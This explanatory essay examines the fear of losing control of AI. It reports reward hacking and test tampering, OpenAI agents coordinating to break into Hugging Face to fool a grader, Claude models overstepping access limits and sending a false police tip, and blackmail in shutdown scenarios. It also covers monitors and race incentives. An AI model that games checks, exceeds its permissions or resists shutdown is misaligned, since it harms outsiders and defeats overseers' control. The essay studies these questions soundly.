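# The fear of losing control of AI and of losing human values in the pursuit of intelligence

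## What is the fear, and what do its terms mean?

Public worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often combines two fears. One is that people will lose the ability to steer AI, meaning to set its direction and change it later. The other is that the pursuit of ever greater machine intelligence will erode what people value in themselves. The Financial Times columnist Martin Wolf raised both in a June 2026 column, which also ran in The Irish Times as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*. He sorted the harms that AI might bring into three rough groups: "a collapse in fundamental human values", huge specific dangers, and widespread disruption. The specific dangers include attacks on the computer systems that daily life depends on and the design of lethal pathogens. He wrote that technologists are pushing everyone at extraordinary speed into a world whose implications people "neither understand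 nor control".

Wolf is not an AI specialist, and he defended the right of non-specialists to judge dangerous technologies. But specialists use several terms in this debate more narrowly than a newspaper reader might expect.

### Agents, frontier models, alignment and self-improvement

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, whereas a simple chatbot only answers. It may create files, do things on websites or hand parts of the job to other agents, with little or no human oversight. This is roughly the definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act. An agent's mistakes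 may therefore take effect without a person acting on them first, unlike a chatbot's.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the label keeps moving to newer models. Lawmakers need a firmer definition, so the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the top group, and gives its maker extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, drafted by experts as part of a code of practice for these companies, assumes that the duties will apply to about 5 to 15 of them, but warns that the fixed threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

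Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people want. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether those people are the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole. Their wishes can conflict, and obedience to one person may be bad for everyone else. In *The bittersweet desire for intelligence*, Kim Dae-shik imagines asking an AI to keep someone from missing an overseas flight, and the AI hacks the airport and shuts it down. The term also applies to social systems. For example, a market is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want from it.

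Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then speeds up the next round. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) presents the process as a chain in which AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on.

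*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" in a structural sense, for a process whose results feed back into it. No single program has to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres together. The process is recursive if the gains from one cycle increase the capacity to make further gains. An AI writing a growing share of a laboratory's code is not enough by itself to make the process recursive.

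Self-improvement matters to the fear because it could raise AI capabilities faster than safety research advances, companies can deliberate, or society can understand and respond. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) lists several start-ups that pursue it, including one named Recursive, and reports that the large AI companies are also thinking hard about it. Researchers disagree about the risks, the timing and whether an intelligence explosion can happen at all, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

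### Competing definitions of loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss-of-control scenarios strictly, as ones in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Their glossary keeps the 2025 edition's wording, "no clear path to regaining control", which leaves more room for argument about cases where recovery is possible but painful. For such a scenario to occur, an AI would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. Bengio and colleagues distinguish these scenarios from the ways AI systems misbehave today. They also set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI too heavily to direct events themselves, an idea close to what other researchers call gradual disempowerment.

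The EU code sets a much lower bar for loss of control, which covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The wording doesn't require the loss to last. The European Commission's list of possible causes includes misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. Companies sign the code voluntarily, but it is a way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

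Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared these and other definitions and concluded that the field had no agreed one. They proposed degrees instead. Their grading depends on severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain.
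- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage or suffering that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events of the greatest severity and permanence, such as human extinction.

The team read 130 works to find where the borders might lie, and extracted 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage, and four of those ended in extinction. A scenario causing d dollars of damage scores 100 × log₁₀(d) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so the maximum score of 100 corresponds to $550 trillion. The border between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. That border scores 62, and damage increases almost 400,000-fold between 62 and 100.

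The grading is more useful than the numbers. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and for persistence, so their graph cannot show a mild harm that nobody can stop. They also left out human disempowerment because its outcome is too uncertain to price.

One incident shows how the definitions differ. A coding agent wiped a production database, the live data that a service runs on, although its instructions forbade any changes. Under the EU wording, this counts as loss of control because the user could not reliably direct the system. Under the wording of the *International AI Safety Report*, it does not, because people regained control without difficulty. On the graded scale, it would be a Deviation, provided the damage stayed well under the billion-dollar threshold. It would also count as loss of control under a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal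 introduced in 2025, because behaving contrary to instructions is enough under the bill's definition.

The code is meant to manage "systemic risks", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One wiped database is unlikely to qualify, even though the accident matches the EU's wording.

Some definitions of control depend on being able to undo a machine's damage, which is different from being able to stop the machine. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control as the point at which the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. The Indian Express' *AI’s real danger is not the future* describes a case that comes closer to this definition. A coding agent working for an archive of historic inscriptions in Bengaluru wrote a faulty command that began deleting files, and for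 four minutes it failed to recognise the cause. The archive lost about 15 per cent of its records. The loss of control over the agent was not permanent, but stopping it did not restore the records.

The meaning that best fits the public fear lies between these extremes: a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter to them. The three abilities come almost directly from the EU code. I use "state" because Bengio and colleagues insist that the loss must persist. Under this definition, a single disobedient act counts as a possible warning, which is also how Casper and Mindermann treat AI behaviour that undermines control during safety tests.

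### Two senses of "core human values"

No official body has defined the values half of the fear, and the phrase "core human values" covers two different things.

In one sense, "human values" means what people prize in human life, such as dignity, responsibility, honesty and care. Wolf's leading example is accountability. After Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, announced a "non-human corporation", Wolf asked to whom an AI that ran a company would answer. A criminal chief executive can go to prison, but Wolf saw no equivalent for a program. In a follow-up in the Financial Times, *We have to manage the AI revolution*, he listed democracy, the rule of law, the accountability of people and institutions, and "even what it means to be human" among the values he thought AI threatened.

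In the other sense it means the qualities behind discovery: the curiosity, effort, judgement and compassion that lead people to seek knowledge and build technology. Wolf touches on these when he asks whether humans will still struggle to understand things or will become "spoon-fed". Kim, a professor at the South Korean university KAIST, imagines a superhuman AI discovering mathematics and physics that people could not grasp after centuries of study. People had hoped to be colleagues in the discovery, he writes, but might instead resemble pets that receive conclusions. Kim does not regard every use of AI as surrender, though. He wrote the column with ChatGPT, which offered examples and objections while he revised its sentences and reorganised its reasoning.

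Values can be lost in one sense but not the other. A country might keep its courts and elections, with a named person answerable for every decision, while most of its citizens stopped trying to work anything out for themselves. Or a nation of keen amateur scientists might let companies run machines that nobody is accountable for. Researchers can learn a good deal about accountability from laws and institutions, but to learn whether curiosity or judgement has weakened, they have to examine what people can do, and choose to do, without the machine. Compassion belongs to both senses. A given change in values may not be a loss at all, since people have often revised their values and been glad of it.

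### The argument that joins the fears

Put together, the two fears form an argument with four premises:

1. Developers push AI capability ever faster.
2. This outruns people's ability to direct and correct the systems.
3. The same push weakens qualities that people prize, including those that made them seek knowledge.
4. People who have lost some of these qualities are less able, or less willing, to regain control.

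If all four premises hold, the pursuit of intelligence could cause people to lose both control of AI and some of what they would need to regain it. But each premise can be true without the others.

In discussing the speed of AI development, Wolf follows the historian Niall Ferguson, who sees two simultaneous arms races, one among a few companies and one between the United States and China. Casper and Mindermann report that revenues from frontier models grew by more than 400 per cent in a year. Revenue measures demand more directly than capability, but it helps to pay for the race. Rapid progress does not by itself mean losing control, because people could still steer far more capable AI if methods of oversight improved just as quickly.

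Casper and Mindermann judge that oversight is falling behind, because AI capabilities, deployment and revenues are rising faster than people's ability to measure and manage the risks. Developers now also use AI to oversee other AI, so staff may struggle to check the oversight itself. People could lose control even if AI progress did not accelerate. For example, a government that gave a mediocre system broad permissions over a power grid, and kept no staff who could run the grid without it, might find the system very hard to correct.

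Human qualities could weaken even if people kept control of AI. A perfectly aligned AI that answered every question well might still leave people with less reason to inquire. Two processes could contribute to this weakening. In value erosion, competition, habit or dependence weakens values that people would want to keep. In deskilling, people lose an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. People could also lose control of AI with their curiosity and skill intact, because the systems had become too fast or too capable for them.

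The combined argument depends most on its last premise, which also has the least support. Some researchers argue that poorer decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, but Bengio and colleagues call such society-wide effects "highly speculative" and find no good methods for measuring them. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* describes the related danger that a human "in the loop" who cannot follow a system's reasoning, or cannot step in quickly enough, may remain legally responsible while controlling very little. This supports the premise only in part, because a fast and opaque system could put even an expert whose skills had not declined in that position. Nor would a decline in the general public's skills be enough to establish the premise if a small number of well-trained specialists could still intervene.

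Wolf's own column, however, suggests that people may become more willing to control AI, whatever their ability to do so. He welcomes their worry about economic and social disruption because it might make room for regulation. If he is right, the two fears may still be justified, but they would concern separate problems with a common cause, and the alarm they produce would be helping people regain control.

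## How could people lose the ability to steer AI, and has it begun?

The idea that machines might escape human direction is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a fairly simple machine and educating it. A teacher who didn't know in detail how the machine worked would press one key for pleasure and another for pain, and the machine would learn to repeat the choices that had turned out well. Turing thought such machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

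Turing did not explain why a cleverer machine would end up in charge. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave one reason in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He worried that people could react too slowly to control a machine, even one with no ambition. They might have full power to stop it and learn too late that they should have, just as a driver who brakes too late hits the wall even if the brakes work. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which patients with sound muscles fall over because they cannot sense the position of their bodies.

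Wiener pointed to existing programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, using tactics the programmers had not foreseen. This was harmless in a game, but a bottle factory set to maximise production might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he thought of stopping it. If people cannot interfere once a machine has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He also doubted that better machines would be easier to command. Slaveholders had wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, and he thought nobody could have both completely.

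I. J. Good's 1965 argument about an intelligence explosion is now famous for the claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Gizmodo pointed out that writers who quote the sentence often omit this condition, along with the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good was arguing for building the machine. His condition leaves a gap, because people would need to know that the machine was docile before they could trust its advice on control.

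### How training could lead to a loss of control

Developers train frontier models rather than writing their goals line by line. In reinforcement learning, one stage of training, the model attempts a task many times and a grader, usually another program, scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score depends on what the grader can detect, so an attempt that merely satisfies the grader may get the same score as one that solves the problem, and training strengthens both kinds of behaviour.

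NIST, the US standards agency, calls the second kind by its usual name, "reward hacking", and warns developers to design training tasks carefully to prevent it. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that an AI is really running a policy that training selected for scoring well, and that the user's request is only a proxy for this. That fits the failures better than it fits everyday use, where it is too sweeping because doing the job is often also what pleases the grader. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agents write in the expected answers to the tests that check their work, or tamper with the tests, sometimes while citing the instruction not to. MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

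Training can also strengthen a habit that is useful in most situations and harmful in others. An agent that tries another approach when the first is blocked will finish more tasks, so rewarding finished tasks favours persistence. Outside training, the obstacle may be a paywall, a missing permission or a deliberate limit, and the agent may try to get around that too. Turing expected something similar. He thought his machine would come to treat whatever had regularly accompanied the pleasure key as desirable.

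IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes a more worrying case, from a November 2025 paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. An experimental model learned to cheat in real coding exercises, then went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that another Anthropic study, from August 2026, also found that cheating learned in training spread to more serious misbehaviour. These experiments show that the spread can happen, but not how often it happens in models that companies release.

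Many goals also give an agent reason to seek the same things. Money, computing power and access help with almost any task, and an agent can't finish a task once someone switches it off. A capable agent might therefore gather resources or resist shutdown even if training never directly rewarded either behavior.

The best-known evidence that AI might resist being shut down comes from tests in 2025. Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company, where it found emails suggesting that it would be shut down and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and other misconduct in up to 96 per cent of the scenarios, and similar patterns in other companies' models. But the tests may not show a model working out that survival serves its goals. Gulf News reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic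 says* that Anthropic came to believe the behaviour originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and that newer models no longer show it. If so, the model was imitating the AI described in that text, and different training could change its behaviour. Anthropic has since published case studies in which agents acted against a user's instructions for other reasons, such as to protect another model or to influence an evaluation.

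People have to notice such behaviour before they can correct it, which is Wiener's problem again. A company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, each leaving a longer record than anybody has time to read. Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts to find four cases in which its models had reached the open internet during tests and attacked real systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations attacked in the first three cases had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them. Human overseers would have trouble noticing such behaviour even if their own skills did not decline.

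When AI helps to build AI, each generation may take less time to build, which would leave people less time to find a flaw before the next one arrives. Developers can also use one model to generate training data for another, which may pass the flaw on.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an independent evaluator, examine what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

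OpenAI restarted its experiments on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw, and the agents were not supposed to have contact with each other. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be completed in the intended way, though they had not planned this. One agent with an impossible task left a request for help in an internal system that all the agents shared. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

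The agents were apparently only trying to pass the test. Within hours, they had found a general way to produce the right answers, but they concluded that an automated grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They began a large joint effort to fool this grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI was not running any such check, so an agent could have passed by handing in its answer.

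This fits much of the mechanism, since agents acquired other people's login details, outside computing capacity and administrator rights over an OpenAI system in pursuit of a test score. It fits poorly with the idea that agents will try to keep themselves running. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and some ended their own runs. If they valued continuing to run, they valued it as a means to other goals, and they gave it up when something else served the group better.

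Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it, as shown in a passage quoted on LessWrong in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, added that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. Nearly all the deception they planned was aimed at the grader.

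People had a chance to intervene earlier. On 4 July, agents overloaded the shared system and caused an outage, which led OpenAI to investigate. It paused a number of tests, worked on a weakness that had given agents administrator rights, and wiped the messages agents had been leaving for each other. A day after the restart, agents were communicating again. OpenAI apparently did not end the attack entirely by itself, either. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them, but do not know which. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

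The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One possible explanation is persistence, since about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent". Another is that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, as one OpenAI researcher noted. Neither explanation has been properly tested. OpenAI also set the inquiry's scope and could remove confidential information from the report, terms that a commenter on LessWrong criticised as far too restrictive. The investigators wrote that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

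The investigators also had too much to read, as many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose copies made up the other 5 per cent of the agents. The model made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and may have misled the investigators in ways they could not detect. Good had hoped that a docile machine would tell people how to control it, but the investigators had to ask a model that had taken part in an incident what had happened, without being sure that it was docile.

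### Unintended actions on real websites

Three months later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms they should have left alone, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and getting around limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than its earlier security incidents. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

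These cases do not all have the same cause. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic attributed most of them to persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. In one evaluation, a public tool on a university's website returned an error, and the model used a weakness in the university's server to complete its calculations. In another, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, misunderstood a website rather than refusing to accept a limit. It had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

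Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was making up sample content and did not mean to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm. But the model sent it on 18 July and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, a delay the police called "unacceptable". According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

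### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI is shortening the time for correction, the companies that build it should see the change first. Anthropic has published some of the most direct figures. Infobae's October 2026 article *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* cites a securities filing by the company for that share. Daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

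A 45-fold rise in code does not mean a 45-fold rise in progress, because much of the code may be trivial and experiments still need computing power and time. The research figure is more relevant to recursive self-improvement, but it is based on Anthropic's own models rating how much AI had contributed. Even if those ratings were generous, that would be unlikely to explain the whole rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months.

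An outside measure shows fast progress and only a hint of acceleration. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its September 2026 analysis found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* then reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take about four months. A single model above the trend might be an ordinary fluctuation. If the gains from AI-led research were compounding, later models should exceed the trend by increasing amounts.

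Together, the figures suggest that AI now contributes heavily to its own development, but they don't yet demonstrate an intelligence explosion. The human share of the work could also shrink further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for deliberate limits on how fast capabilities advance, so that safety work can keep up. But faster development also helps safety in one way, because fixes reach new models sooner. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said that the disregard for possible harm in its earlier security incidents had "shifted considerably" in the models it trained afterwards.

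### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published the first results of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly compares models on the same tests. One measure is how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, calculated as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

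The table's rates for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and the rest come from Gray Swan.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
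| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Making models more capable evidently does not have to make them cheat often, since some of the most capable cheat least. Cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8 to almost 63 per cent. However, these rates do not measure how serious the cheating is, whether a model would resist correction, or whether people would catch it. Cawley (2026) gives the reason for concern in his title, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. That inference is plausible, given Anthropic's experiments on how cheating spreads, but these rates do not test it.

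Low cheating rates may also rise when tasks get harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. It suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. The Hugging Face attack began with impossible tasks, and a low cheating rate on ordinary tasks is least reassuring for tasks like those.

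At a rate of 0.8 per cent, about 80 of every 10,000 runs would involve cheating, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. Agents that can communicate may also share what they find and so change what other agents do, which a test of agents working alone will miss.

### Was it negligence, and was the damage small?

Human carelessness played a large part in these incidents. Days after an outage had revealed a problem, OpenAI ran agents in a shared system that did not keep them apart, on tasks that many of them could not complete honestly. In Anthropic's security incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. All four cases occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and The Next Web concluded that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". On this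 view, the remedy is better engineering, and talk of losing control understates the engineers' responsibility.

Negligence explains how the agents got the opportunity but not what they did with it, because agents with similar opportunities behaved differently. One Anthropic research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was not part of the exercise. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test environments* describes how Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that releasing harmful software on the internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and continued. Fifteen real systems installed the software. The false instructions make this case less damning, but the OpenAI agents knew that they were attacking something outside their task, and hundreds went ahead.

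Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation, separate from the companies' own tests, also found unauthorised actions online by agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models. People will keep making configuration errors, so it matters whether an agent stops when it encounters one.

The damage so far has been limited. The agents at Hugging Face obtained private database records and code, which is serious for the company but far from catastrophic. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators nevertheless called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The limited damage is less reassuring because it was due partly to the agents' narrow aim rather than to barriers. They were looking for information about a grader, and their interest fell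 when they did not find it. With a different aim, agents with the same access might have done far more harm.

On the other hand, "the last one" is a guess. People could also still respond: Hugging Face shut out the agents that were still running, OpenAI took the main model out of use, and Anthropic added safeguards. On this evidence, a lasting loss of control has not begun, but there has been a run of shorter failures in which people noticed late or regained control partly by luck.

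### Does "normal technology" still describe AI?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case against expecting worse, though it predates these developments. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. It distinguishes between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. A laboratory may improve its models quickly, but hospitals, courts and factories have to reorganise their work, satisfy regulators and learn where the new tools fail. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, which gives people time to adapt.

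Narayanan and Kapoor also rejected the assumption that a very capable AI would inevitably escape control. They argued that capability differs from power and that people decide how much power to give a system. They expected people to spend a growing share of their work supervising AI, using familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limits on access. In their view, an AI that took its instructions too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They saw deception as an engineering problem to deal with during development and use.

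The 2026 incidents have weakened the part of the argument about minor jobs coming first. The argument depends on testing being a safe stage, where developers find faults before they can hurt anyone. In July, agents caused harm during testing, and the victims were outsiders who had not adopted them. Slow adoption by hospitals does not protect anyone from an agent that breaks out of a laboratory's test environment.

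If Anthropic's figures for code and research are roughly right, adoption has also been very fast inside an AI company, a workplace that matters more than most. Such a company can use a new model to help build the next one without waiting for a regulator or retraining an industry. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this is a single unusual sector, and that faster research still has to pass through the same slow institutions before it transforms the economy. That answer holds for most economic effects, but it is weaker for loss of control, which could start inside the company.

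The evidence better supports Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary safeguards. The wide spread in cheating rates suggests that developers' choices make a large difference. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* experiments, simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 87.7 per cent, without making the agents worse at their tasks. These figures imply a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. Several of the failures in July also involved neglect of precautions that the two recommended, such as limits on access.

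Anthropic has since put some of these precautions in place. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When the company checked recent evaluations that used its own isolation tools, it found no model that had broken through them to reach something outside. It found additional configuration errors that models had used, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

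## Why do companies that fear losing control keep building?

Many of the people who fear losing control of AI are helping to build it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities might advance faster than people can understand and control them once AI automates AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing, or "pacing", AI progress, but did not offer to stop building AI themselves.

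If they are right, a company can believe that everyone should go slower and still expect to lose by going slower itself.

### The race as a problem of incentives

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this idea into a small mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

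A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any rival's. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But if the team would have won anyway, which has a 1/n chance, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), and teams choose total safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

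For example, suppose e is 1 and μ is 2, so that the possible spread in skill is twice the advantage a team could gain by dropping every precaution. Two teams would choose total safety, but five would choose s = 0.4, a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the five teams were half as hostile to each other, the chance would fall to 20 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also increases when teams know how much progress they and their rivals have made. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, their formulas give no chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind.

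These results have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and they are less likely to win against more competitors. When skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, the race can be safer if every team knows the others' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

The model is too simple to forecast anything. Its race has one finish line, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, were still being tested at a company that had not won the race. The model is more useful for showing which changes would make a race safer.

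In a smaller example of the trap, with invented numbers, two companies each value winning at 100, a rival's win at 20 and a disaster at 0. If both are careful, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 5 per cent, so each can expect 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 57. If only one rushes, it wins 80 per cent of the time, but the risk rises to 15 per cent. If both rush, each again wins half the time, but the risk rises to 25 per cent. The table shows what one company can expect from each choice.

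| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 57 | 30.6 |
| Company rushes | 71.4 | 45 |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and each ends up with 45, even though each would have got 57 if both had been careful. Neither has misjudged the danger, and a company that knew these numbers and was frightened by them would still rush.

Suppose each company minds losing less and values a rival's win at 80 rather than 20, while the technology is no safer than before. If the rival is careful, being careful is then worth 85.5 and rushing 81.6. If the rival rushes, being careful is worth 71.4 and rushing 67.5. Being careful is the better choice in both cases as long as each company values a rival's win at more than about 67.

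### The builders' reasons to continue

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has described his motives in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he started as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the most effective way to speed up that work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth.

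These are reasons for somebody to build AI, but weaker reasons for Anthropic to build it before a competitor does, because a cure from a rival's AI would save the same patients. If companies took that seriously, they would value a rival's win more, and the example above suggests that they would then be more careful. But some patients would die waiting if AI were delayed, and neither model includes that harm.

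The fear of letting others take the lead explains more of the hurry. Amodei argues that if companies like his do not build AI, authoritarian powers may end up controlling it. In the race model, this fear counts as high enmity. It may be justified, since a dictatorship with a decisive lead in AI could be terrible, but it is also what makes rushing worthwhile for the companies.

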